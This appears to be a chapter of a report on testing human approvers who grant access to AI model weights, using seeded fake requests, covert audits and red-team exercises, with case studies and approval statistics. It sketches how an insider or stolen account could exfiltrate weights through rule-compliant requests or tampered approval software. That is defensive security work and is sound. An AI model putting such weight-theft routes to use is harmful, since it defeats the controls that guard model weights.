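Disguise matters in annotation too. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, had 90 people choose the better of two answers from an AI model. Some hidden checks were ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". On the rest of the work, the accuracy gap between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one was larger for the ordinary-looking checks. This may be partly because those checks require the same judgment as the rest of the work, which is also a reason to prefer them. An access request that says "refuse this if you are reading"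 would catch only approvers who read nothing.

Liu and colleagues also derived how an annotator would respond to a bonus for passing such checks. As the number of checks grows, a diligent annotator becomes nearly certain to pass, so he can reduce his effort until he is only just good enough to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks, so quadrupling the checks only about halves it. If his effort stayed fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that if a company required approvers to catch 80% of seeds, some would make only enough effort to catch about 80%.

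Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, tests the volunteers who review its posts. According to Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?*, some reviewers were approving everything, so the sites began mixing in old posts already known to be very good or very bad. Reviewers learn immediately whether they passed, and can be suspended from reviewing if they fail repeatedly. Software chooses the posts, largely based on users' past votes, and sometimes chooses badly. It also hides the vote count and the author so that the test isn't obvious, which may lead a reviewer to mistake a good old post for a new copy of it and reject it. Hiding these details can change the right answer, and the same could happen with an access request if testers remove too much of its history.

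Reviewers can often recognize a Stack Exchange test by opening the original post. The site accepts this because anyone who has looked that far has already reviewed the post. Likewise, an access approver who identifies a seeded request by reading the project record has done his job and should get credit for it. But if he recognizes it only because a tester's name was accidentally left on the form, he hasn't reviewed the request.

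The comparison with annotation has limits because annotators judge many items, while an approver of weight access may see four requests a week. Seeding at a rate of one-fifth of 2,000 requests a year would also take 400 seeds. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that building enough good known-answer items, with enough variety, takes a lot of lead time. It considers them ideal for work with strictly defined rules, which describes checking a request against a written policy better than guessing a colleague's motives.

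### The request that breaks no rule

Every flaw in the table breaks a rule, but a skilled insider would steal the weights with a request that follows them all. She would cite a real project she works on, ask for access for the afternoon she needs, and name an approved cluster. Then she would run her experiment and copy the weights. Her request isn't bad by the definition used here, because the company's own rules would have the approver grant it, so even approvers who caught every seeded request for a year would have no chance of stopping her.

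Enforcing the rules would limit even an attacker who writes a perfect request. If approvers reliably cut excessive durations and refuse unknown destinations, she gets only a few hours on a cluster that the company has chosen and can monitor. If they don't, she can ask for ninety days on a machine she controls. She must also have a real project that requires the weights, which excludes most employees and makes things harder for an outsider using a stolen account. The value of these limits depends on whether the approved clusters actually prevent copying, which seeded requests don't test.

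Testers can also plant requests that look legitimate on the form and fail only when the approver checks elsewhere. If the policy requires approvers to confirm unusual requests with the requester, Farid could be told to answer that he never filed one, so only an approver who messages him will catch the request. This imitates a stolen account well, but not an insider, who would confirm her own request.

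Poor results on the easy seeds are more informative than good ones. An approver who fails to notice that a project has closed is unlikely to see through a careful lie, although he might if he knows the requester well and senses that something is wrong. Good results show only that he enforces the rules. Making the seeds harder helps only up to a point. If no record or question could expose the flaw, an approver can't refuse the request without also refusing honest colleagues whose requests look the same.

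## Whether approvers may be deceived

Ruth's test works only because Farid gives Ines a false answer and nobody tells her the truth for two days. Opponents of seeding object to that lie because Ines relied on a colleague and the company used that to test her. They also point out that planted requests take time from real work, and that a manager with a list of misses may punish people for honest mistakes. Approvers who know that some odd requests are fake could also start to assume that any odd request is probably a test.

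Several of these complaints came up together in 2021, when Linux developers confronted university researchers who had deliberately sent them faulty code.

### The Linux patches

Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers known as maintainers review each patch before it can be added. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent them patches from anonymous Gmail accounts. Each was meant to fix a minor fault while introducing a new one that was hard to see. Wu and Lu called these patches "hypocrite commits" and claimed that an attacker could use them to get harmful code past review, partly because the kernel's complexity hides harmful side effects.

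The evidence for that claim was thin. The program committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, later counted five patches. The researchers had sent one by accident, and another turned out to be a valid fix, which the maintainers accepted. The other three were faulty. The maintainers accepted none of them, but their reasons did not necessarily involve the planted bugs, so they may not have noticed the flaws. Three patches are also too few to estimate a hit rate. The committee concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

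The committee had been slow to see the ethical problem. One reviewer raised it briefly, but nobody followed up. After the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues complained to the conference in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They wrote that the study had burdened overworked developers and could damage trust between academics and open-source projects. The conference chairs then told the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. The committee kept the paper, but later said it was a mistake to have sought the board's ruling after the experiment and found that the researchers had given the board too little detail.

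The open conflict began in April 2021 over five other patches that the same research group had sent the maintainers. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) described these patches as poor in quality but honest. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, disagreed. He wrote that he would "ban all future contributions from your University" and remove its earlier contributions (It's FOSS, 2021). The university suspended the research on April 21, the day its computer science leaders learned the details. The researchers apologized three days later and withdrew the paper on April 26. Wu and Lu (2021) explained that they did not want to benefit from an improper study or have others copy its method.

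The three bad patches left the maintainers unsure which of the university's past contributions they could trust. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the foundation's advisory board had 435 of those contributions checked again. Reviewers found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Kroah-Hartman said in TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that more than 80 developers helped with the reviews and repairs.

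Some of that doubt was unfair. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021), a reply to the board's findings, the kernel developer Pavel Machek pointed out that the researchers had deceived nobody in 2021, yet a kernel announcement on April 29 still described the university's patches as bad-faith submissions. He asked whether the maintainers owed an apology too. On May 9, Kees Cook of the advisory board accepted the researchers' apology and thanked them for their earlier fixes.

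An ordinary seeding program could do similar damage on a smaller scale. After Ines learns that Farid lied to her, she may distrust his next real request, or a new employee's request that merely looks clumsy. Testers can reduce this distrust by spreading the tests over many requesters and making clear at the debriefing that Farid was following instructions.

The Linux study was also worse than Ruth's test because nobody in charge of the kernel had agreed to it, the researchers did not debrief the maintainers, and no technical block kept a faulty patch out of the kernel if a maintainer accepted it. The conference committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have taught at least as much with far less risk. A simulation is a weaker alternative for access approvals, because approvers may perform better in a study than at work. Radiologists who read planted cases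 found more cancers in a study session than in their normal work.

### Asking the reviewers first

In September 2021, a contributor to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list proposed a similar test but asked for opinions first. *Mock introducing vulnerability in important Bitcoin projects* (Prayank, 2021) proposed opening new accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and submitting changes that fixed a known problem while adding a vulnerability. Prayank would record how reviewers responded, keep anything harmful out of the software, and publish the results. The test would cover ten projects over the next six months.

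One developer thought the test was a good exercise and suggested that Prayank first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each account name, much as Ruth sends a fingerprint of her list to an auditor. Ruben Somsen, writing for the list's moderators, objected that the test would deceive reviewers "one-sidedly", make them more suspicious of each other and create a lot of work for them. He reminded Prayank of the Linux case and asked for confirmation, before the test went ahead, that contributors welcomed it. A fingerprint would not have met these objections, because it would prove only that Prayank had been running a test.

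Prayank replied that reviewers should judge the code and not its author, so the test involved no trust, and that government agencies would not ask permission before trying the same thing. The first point leaves out what reviewers have agreed to do. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, written after the Minnesota case, developers have consented to receive good-faith contributions but not deliberately flawed ones. The second point is a good reason to want a test, but it does not give an outsider the right to run one. Prayank also suggested that the maintainers could run the exercise themselves, which is much closer to what a company does when it tests its own approvers.

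### What simulated phishing does to staff

Companies routinely deceive their staff with fake phishing emails, and two large field experiments have measured the effects. In *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a large company with logistics, finance and transport businesses sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. It randomly divided the employees into twelve groups, which differed in whether they saw a warning above the email, whether a training page appeared after they fell for a fake email, and what feedback they got for reporting suspicious mail.

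About a third of the employees clicked at least once. The training groups did worse than the groups that got no training, entering a password or doing something similarly dangerous 2,730 times against 2,155. Reading the training page was voluntary, so the result is weak evidence about compulsory courses. In a survey afterward, which only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

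Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. Over eight months in 2023, they studied ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system. One randomly chosen group saw only an error page after clicking, and four others saw different kinds of training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a course may be more careful to begin with.

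These results weaken the earlier evidence from six health care institutions, whose staff clicked on fewer fake emails in later campaigns. That study had no untrained group, and Ho and colleagues found that the choice of email mattered much more than training. Only 1% or 2% of recipients fell for some emails, while over 30% fell for others.

A company should therefore be wary of justifying deception by its training value. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller study by Lain's group in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning staff of consequences for failing future tests. If the benefit comes mostly from a reminder, an honest reminder may be enough. A seeded request could still teach more than a fake email, because Ruth discusses the missed flaw with Ines in person. Neither experiment tested that kind of conversation.

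The experiments are much better evidence that such tests can be used for measurement. Employees who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, while the same number of employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times. Adding more detail to the warning made no significant difference. A company could use seeded requests in the same way, for example to learn whether approvers catch more requests for closed projects when the form shows the project's end date.

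Lain and colleagues acknowledge that phishing experiments like theirs can waste time and make employees distrust their company, but judged that the scientific value justified these drawbacks. The company canceled a ninth email, which imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive, because it caused confusion. It also put warnings only on its fake emails, so some employees may have learned to take a warning as the sign of an exercise. Approvers could likewise learn to treat odd requests as tests if most of the odd requests they see are planted.

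An approver who suspects that a request is a test might refuse it, which does no harm, or approve it, since a test grants nothing. Approving it is dangerous because the request could be real. A company can discourage this by telling approvers that approving a seeded request counts as a miss, even if they suspected a test.

### What approvers can agree to

The Minnesota researchers wrote in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) that they did not ask the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". Telling the maintainers which patches were bad would certainly have ruined the test. But a tester can disclose less than that, and Wu and Lu later said that they should have sought approval from the community's leaders.

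| Form of consent | Objections it answers | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Shows ordinary behavior until somebody finds out about the tests |
| General notice that tests occur | Approvers did not know the company might deceive them | May make approvers more careful all year |
| Agreement to written rules | Approvers also had no say in how the company uses the results | Probably similar, with more care soon after signing |

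The phishing company told its employees that it ran exercises, but it did not ask for their consent to the study or debrief them, apart from showing the training page to some who failed. A third of them still clicked. The radiologists in the breast-screening study gave written consent and still missed many of the planted cancers. The phishing study, by Lain and colleagues, had no group that was unaware of the exercises, so it can't show how much notice changed behavior.

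For access to model weights, getting approvers' advance agreement to be tested is worth the loss of surprise, which is small because they can't save their attention for tests that may come at any time. The company can put the terms in the document people accept when they become approvers. They should specify roughly how often tests occur, who sees the results, and how soon the testers will tell an approver about a test. They could also ban certain lies, such as an invented family emergency, which would exploit an approver's kindness and teach him little about checking.

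By agreeing, Ines accepted in advance that the company might sometimes deceive her in this way, and on what terms. She is still deceived, since she believes Farid on the day. Her freedom to refuse also matters, because an employee may sign out of fear for her job. The company should therefore let people turn down the approver's role without penalty. Some will have no realistic choice, perhaps because only they know the systems, and for them the agreement is closer to notice than to consent.

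Testing employees is justified more by their duty than by their consent. Approvers accept responsibility for the company's most valuable files and are paid for it, so the company has good reason to check how they carry it out. The company also pays for the time the tests take. Sixty planted requests a year, at ten minutes each, would take ten hours of approvers' time in total. The University of Minnesota had no such relationship with the Linux kernel's maintainers. Some had employers who paid for their work on Linux, but none had agreed to answer to the university, and the researchers used the maintainers' time for their own paper. In a volunteer project, the leaders can approve a testing program, but each reviewer should be able to opt out.

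### Scores and consequences

When approvers face few tests, their individual scores can be mostly luck, even though it looks fair to score each person on his own decisions. In the phishing study by Lain and colleagues, 1,448 people clicked on at least two of the eight emails. The researchers call them "repeated clickers", which suggests unusual carelessness. But chance would have produced about 1,200 of them even if everyone who saw the same kind of warning had been equally likely to click and the eight emails had been equally tempting. The gap suggests that some employees probably were more careless than others, but a manager could not have identified them from a list of repeated clickers. Ho and colleagues likewise found that avoiding one fake email was a poor predictor of avoiding later ones.

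The company in Lain's study said it would not use the data to assess employees' performance. A company testing weight approvals could make the same promise and publish only the group's hit rate. But a group score can hide one approver who agrees to everything, and if there are ten approvers, that person makes a tenth of all decisions.

Testers can look for such a person without ranking everyone else. If a typical approver misses one easy seed in ten, his chance of missing four out of four is one in 10,000. Ruth's department could keep individual results to itself and tell an approver's manager only after a run of misses that luck can't plausibly explain. The rules should state in advance how many misses that takes.

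The evidence on what to do about people who fail is weak. Airports send low-scoring screeners back for training, but Ho and colleagues cite a study of hospital staff who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years. After a compulsory intensive course, they still failed more often than their colleagues. The course may have helped, since they could have improved and still been worse than average. Threats may help a little too, since the warning emails worked as well as training, but those emails also reminded people that phishing exists.

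Punishment can also discourage people from admitting mistakes, which these comparisons don't measure. In Lain's study, 6% of the untrained employees who fell for a fake email reported it immediately. The company wants an approver to do the same if he realizes in the evening that he shouldn't have approved a request that morning, because the security team may still be able to revoke the access before anyone copies the weights. If he could be fired for the mistake, he has a reason not to report it.

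Rewarding vigilance looks more promising. Employees who received confirmation that an email they had reported was malicious went on to report more than employees who received no such confirmation. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the feedback, because the second group included people who had reported only harmless emails. Still, thanking an approver who catches a seeded request takes almost no effort.

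Retraining is appropriate for approvers who didn't know where to look, and a lighter workload for those who had no time. Discipline is appropriate for deliberate conduct, such as sharing a security key, running a script that approves every request, or warning colleagues about a test.

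## How many tests are needed, and what a second approver adds

Suppose an AI company receives 400 requests for model weights a year and seeds bad ones at a rate of 3%, about the rate at which the airport in the 2025 study projected weapons onto bags. That gives it 12 tests a year. If its approvers refuse all 12, a manager still can't conclude that they catch every bad request, because approvers who miss one in ten would also get a perfect score 28% of the time.

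### What a perfect score rules out

Call the true miss rate m. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect another, the chance that approvers refuse all n bad requests is (1 − m)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of m at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an approver catches all 12 bad requests in 12 tests, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is 22%. If the true miss rate were any higher, the chance of a perfect score would be less than 5%. For n tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation gives 25% for 12 tests and becomes more accurate as n grows.

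| Seeds as a share of 400 requests | Tests | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 5% | 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 10% | 40 | 7% | 11% |
| 15% | 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 25% | 100 | 3% | 5% |

The bound is the worst rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate is probably lower. Still, a company needs about 60 tests without a miss to tell its board that fewer than one in twenty bad requests would get through. For fewer than one in a hundred, it needs 299 without a miss, nearly as many as its real requests.

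It takes fewer tests to show that approvers are failing than to show that they're reliable. If they miss six of the 12 bad requests, their true miss rate is very likely above 24%, which is reason enough to act. But 12 tests are too few to show that an approval process works.

The bound also applies only to the mix of flaws the testers planted. If they plant 12 seeds for each of five flaws, the 5% bound holds for that mix, but the bound for any single flaw is 22%.

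Comparing one year with another takes many more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 90%, a company would need about 200 tests in each period. At 60 tests a year, that would take more than three years of testing before the change and more than three after it. A company that retrains its approvers and sees the hit rate go from 48 out of 60 to 54 out of 60 shouldn't yet conclude that the training caused the rise.

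### What sixty tests cost

Planting 60 seeds a year instead of 12 takes little of the approvers' time. If each request needs two approvals and each approval takes ten minutes, the approvers together spend 20 hours a year on 60 seeds, against four hours on 12. The testers spend more time. If Ruth, the internal auditor who planted a request in Farid's name, needs three hours to prepare each seed, brief the requester and talk to the approvers afterward, 12 seeds take her about a week and 60 take her more than a month. She also has to find colleagues willing to let her use their names, and to plant some good requests that look suspicious.

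A high seeding rate also gives an approver reason to think that a suspicious request is probably a test, even if the company investigates every refusal in the same way. Suppose he catches 80% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones. With 12 seeds among 400 real requests, about a third of the requests he flags are tests. With 60 seeds, about 70% are.

A month of one auditor's time is well worth spending to protect files as valuable as the weights of a leading model. The company could plant 60 bad requests in the first year, when it knows least about its approvers, then drop to about 20 a year if the results are good. Spreading 60 tests over several years takes less of the auditor's time each year, but if approvers, rules or software change in between, the combined figure won't describe any particular year.

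### Ranking approvers

Twelve seeded requests might be enough to show that the quorum approves too many of them, but they can't show which approver is weakest, because each approver sees only some of the 12. If five approvers share the work and each request needs two of them, each approver reviews about five of 12 seeded requests, or about 24 of 60.

At the airport, roughly 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reliability would fall to about 0.36 with 24 tests per person, 0.22 with 12 and 0.10 with five, so most of the variation in scores would be due to luck.

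If five approvers each catch 80% of bad requests and each gets 12 tests, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about three, for instance 11 catches against eight. A manager who reads that as 92% against 67% might retrain one person and praise another when the difference is due only to chance.

This calculation assumes that approvers differ as much as airport screeners do, which nobody has measured. Screeners train on the same images and must recertify, which should make them perform alike. Approvers may never have taken a test, and one may approve everything. If four approvers caught 90% of bad requests and a fifth caught 40%, 12 tests each would give a reliability of about 0.8, which is good enough for decisions about individuals.

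Reliability is also the wrong measure for some purposes. Buser and colleagues point out that it shows how well scores separate people, not how precise any one person's score is. A run of misses can still identify someone who isn't reviewing, but the threshold for flagging someone has to allow for the number of approvers. An approver with a true hit rate of 80% has about a 2% chance of missing six or more of 12 bad requests. With ten such approvers, there is an 18% chance that at least one misses that many.

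### When two approvers miss the same request

Companies require a second approval because two people should miss fewer bad requests than one. How many fewer depends on whether their misses are independent, meaning that one approver missing a bad request doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too. If they are independent, the chance that both miss a bad request is the product of their miss rates. For example, if each misses 20% of bad requests, both will miss the same one 4% of the time.

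When misses tend to coincide, the chance is higher. For two approvers with the same miss rate m, it is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent approvers to 1 for approvers who always miss the same requests. With m at 20%, a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%, so more than twice as many bad requests get through as independence would predict. With a correlation of 1, both miss 20% of the time, and the company pays for a second approver who adds nothing.

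Two approvers who decide independently can still tend to miss the same bad requests, because some are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all bad requests are easy and each approver misses 5% of those, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%. Each approver then misses 20% overall. Both miss 0.25% of the easy requests and about 12% of the hard ones. Both therefore miss 6.25% of all bad requests, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.14 between their misses. The second approver is least reliable on the hard requests, where a second check is most needed and which a clever thief would choose.

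Two approvers who lack the same information miss the same bad requests. If neither can open the project record, neither will notice that the project has closed. Pairing a project lead with a security engineer should make their misses less correlated, because one knows the work and the other knows the systems.

Requiring a second approver can let more bad requests through if a refusal doesn't end the request. Suppose a company needs any two of five approvers to agree, and a request that one person refuses goes to the next. A bad request then fails only if at least four of the five refuse it. If each approver independently misses 20% of bad requests, about 26% get through, compared with 20% for a single approver whose refusal is final.

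### Measuring the overlap

Seeded requests can show how much two approvers' misses overlap, provided the testers record each approver's decision on each seed. Here are invented results for 60 seeds sent to the same two approvers.

| | Ben refuses | Ben approves |
|---|---|---|
| Amira refuses | 41 | 7 |
| Amira approves | 7 | 5 |

Each approver missed 12 of the 60 seeds, or 20%. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same seed 4% of the time, or on 2.4 seeds, but both missed the same five. Solving the formula above for ρ gives (5/60 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.27.

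That estimate is rough. Two independent approvers with 12 misses each would have at least five in common about 5% of the time, so the data suggest a positive correlation, but its size is uncertain. With only 12 seeds, the expected number of joint misses is 0.5 if the approvers are independent and 1.1 if the correlation is 0.3, a difference too small for any company to detect in one year.

If the log records only that the quorum refused 55 bad requests and approved five, the company learns that its quorum misses about 8% of bad requests, but not whether it has two fairly good approvers whose misses overlap, or one who misses 8% and another who approves everything. In the second case, the company would be relying entirely on one person and wouldn't find out until she was away.

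Many approval systems would lose this information because they close a request at the first refusal and never show it to the second approver. For seeded requests, the software should still collect the second approver's decision, without telling him about the first refusal.

Testing whether Ben relies on Amira's approval takes a further test, because he may behave differently when he can see that she has approved. Testers can ask Amira to approve certain seeds on purpose, then show Ben her approval on a random half of them and hide it on the rest. With 30 seeds in each half, the comparison would probably reveal a large effect, such as a miss rate that rises from 20% to 50%, but not a modest one.

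A company can test an AI approver thousands of times, so sample size is no longer the main difficulty. For example, *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI code reviewers on about 1,000 harmful changes each. But two copies of one model would probably miss many of the same bad requests, so requiring both to approve may add little.

### Less effort when somebody else is checking

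The formula for joint misses takes each person's miss rate as given, but psychologists have found that the rate often rises when people share a task. People tend to do less work when they think somebody else is doing the same work, which psychologists call social loafing.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in a simulated chemical plant control room. An automatic system diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening two raw readings while also doing two other jobs. Half of the 36 participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same chambers and that the researchers would judge only the pair's joint result.

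Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked about 112, and people with a partner about 85. When a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had fully checked it, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both partners had checked as often as the solo workers, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. People with partners also checked less as the session went on, while people working alone checked more.

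Nearly all the participants were students. The system never failed, so the researchers measured how much people checked but not whether anyone caught a fault. According to Cymek and colleagues, a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues also found that people who thought they had a partner checked less and were more likely to overlook a failure. But solo workers in that experiment checked nearly everything, which left too little room for improvement to show whether a pair could do better.

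The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures for people to find. People who worked with a partner and expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair of them together did no better than one person alone. People who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as solo workers, and their pairs found more failures than one person alone. In the experiment in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, people also loafed less when told that researchers would track each person's results.

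Seeding therefore has a use beyond measurement, because approvers can expect to learn their own results. Ruth can tell Ben privately that he missed a seed, without ranking anyone. However, the laboratory participants expected feedback at the end of a session that lasted under an hour, so nobody knows whether a few seeds a year would have the same effect on someone who approves requests for years.

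Loafing also limits how large a quorum should be. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, calculated what happens if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In Cymek and colleagues' account, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but larger crews become less reliable and eventually do worse than one person alone. The 15% is an assumption, so the calculation shows that adding approvers can backfire but not at what number.

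### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have required second checks for far longer than AI companies have, usually also because an error can be irreversible. Before giving certain drugs, two nurses confirm the patient, the drug and the dose. The evidence that this works is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers 13 studies and rates three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

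At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched nearly 300 nurses give 5,140 doses. The policy required an independent check for 3,563 of them, meaning the two nurses must not tell each other what they expected to find. They checked independently for only 36 of those doses, or 1%. For over 92%, a second nurse checked after the first had already shared something, such as the name of the drug. Doses with a double-check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. Nurses who chose to double-check when they didn't have to made fewer errors, perhaps because they asked for help when they were unsure.

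The hospital's records would have shown that nurses almost always followed the policy. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* makes the more general point that a documented double-check may be neither independent nor attentive.

Planted errors give a better measure of what a second check can add. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, gave emergency and intensive-care nurses a simulated case with deliberate medication errors. Pairs told to double-check caught the error more often than pairs told to use a single check (seven of 21 against two of 22), but most of the double-checking pairs still missed it.

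A larger simulation, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, compared single checks with truly independent double checks. Nurses caught 66% of the planted errors with a single check and 78% with two. If their misses had been independent and each nurse had checked as carefully as when working alone, pairs would have caught about 89%. The gain came entirely from experienced nurses, whose detection rose from 63% to 82%. Detection among nurses with less than five years' experience fell from 73% to 67%, a drop that could be due to chance. There was also evidence that these nurses checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would check after them. Double-checking added about five minutes per set of medicines.

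Some evidence is more encouraging. In one randomized trial on real wards, double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. ECRI, a patient-safety organization, lists simulations and hospital reviews in which second checks caught 15% to 95% of errors. The 15% comes from an experiment in which second nurses used a checklist to catch medicines meant for another patient. They caught 80% when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity.

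Planted errors can show this kind of improvement quickly. For weight access, the equivalent of the prompt might be a line on the approval form asking for the project's end date, which an approver can find only by opening the record.

### Hiding the first decision

An approver who sees that a colleague has already approved a request has a good reason to relax. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarizes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less over time, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

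The main experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, and half of them received boards that a robot had apparently checked first. The robot marked 95% of the defects but missed five near the end. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

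The students who followed the robot still uncovered almost all of each board, took their time, and reported working hard. But they searched less attentively, which a log of clicks and minutes would not have shown. This is a serious concern for a company that judges approvers by review time. The second check still caught about two-thirds of what the robot had missed.

Approval software can hide each approver's decision from the other until both have decided, which the Sydney hospital's policy could not do. An approver may then spend ten minutes on a request that a colleague has already refused, but few requests are refused, so little time is wasted.

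It is harder to decide whether approvers should share what they have learned. If Amira messages Farid and gets a plausible answer, passing it to Ben saves Farid an interruption. But if the answer is false, it misleads both approvers, and their misses become correlated for a reason unrelated to effort. A company could let them share records that anyone can verify, such as a link to the experiment plan, but hide notes such as "confirmed with requester".

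Another option is to make the two approvers responsible for different checks. One could check whether the project needs the weights, and the other could check the destination and duration. Each flaw then gets only one check, so the process is better only if people check more carefully when a task is theirs alone. Suppose dividing the work cuts each person's miss rate from 20% to 10%. Bad requests would then get through 10% of the time. Two approvers who both review everything would let more through if the correlation between their misses is above about 0.4, and fewer if it is lower.

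## Red-team exercises against a quorum

A red-team exercise is an authorized attack on the whole approval process by testers who have a goal, such as getting a credential for a model's weights, and who change their plan as they learn. It covers methods a thief could use that Ruth's seeded requests don't test, such as waiting until the careful approver is on vacation or tampering with the software that tells approvers what they are approving. Ruth's requests all reach the approvers by the normal route, and anyone who opens the right record can find the flaw.

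Ruth can plant twenty similar requests and count the refusals. A red team whose first attempt fails works out why and tries something else, so its second attempt is a different test by better-informed testers. A hit rate over such attempts would mean very little. The team instead describes a few attempts in detail, including what each approver did and where the process stopped the attempt, if it did.

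Governments have published more than companies have about covert tests of gatekeepers. Most of the government tests fall between the two methods, because the testers attack the whole process but follow a fixed plan.

### Undercover at the checkpoint

In 2015, ABC News reported that US airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. In one test, according to Security Magazine, an undercover agent set off a metal detector, and the screeners who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The result came from a leaked classified report, according to Government Executive's *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January’s Passenger Screening Debacle* (2015). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, has never published the official figure.

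The official account has no numbers but more detail about the design. In *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee, Inspector General John Roth (2015) said that auditors without special training had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them. The auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole and found failures of technology, procedure and human judgment, as well as some missing layers of security.

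The 67 failures don't measure the screeners' miss rate. A covert test also records a failure when a body scanner doesn't flag an item, which leaves the person watching its display with nothing to notice.

The inspector general's office tested again, at 20 airports, and reported in September 2017. An ABC News source put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to Fortune (2017). The two rounds' figures are weak evidence of progress because both reached the public through unofficial channels, and the rounds covered different numbers of airports and may have used different items. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that TSA had closed only one of the eight recommendations from the second round.

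### Why local testers got better results

TSA also tests its own checkpoints. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared tests run by each airport's own TSA staff with the same tests run by staff from headquarters. It drew on about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught less when the testers came from headquarters, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for trustworthy results. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed.

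GAO's auditors saw why when they watched some of the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognized a test because the staff always used the same bag. Meanwhile, TSA had been reporting the airports' flattering figures to the White House budget office every quarter.

A second TSA office had better methods. It told an airport's security director about a test only just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round, because word spreads once one checkpoint finds out. It chose airports at random and set its rules for discarding results in advance, so that nobody could drop a result because it was awkward. It ran 280 tests of one plan at larger airports. Repeating the same plan let the office report a detection rate with a margin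 of error, which a red team that keeps changing its approach cannot do.

Finding a weakness did not mean that anyone fixed it. From 2015 to September 2018, that office submitted nine vulnerabilities to TSA's resolution process, which had formally resolved none of them. In some cases it took up to seven months to decide which office should start. GAO (2019) later testified that the department then added deadlines. But CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described a more recent classified audit that had stalled inside the department. Former secretary Kristi Noem had sworn that the department had implemented all of the audit's recommendations, but a March 2026 memo from the inspector general undercut her testimony.

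### Fictitious companies

A license application resembles an access request more than a suitcase does, because an official must decide whether to believe the applicant. For GAO's 2016 report *Nuclear Security*, investigators set up three fictitious companies and leased an empty space for each. Each company applied for a license to hold radioactive material in a quantity just below the level at which stricter rules begin. The investigators did nothing to make the spaces look like working businesses.

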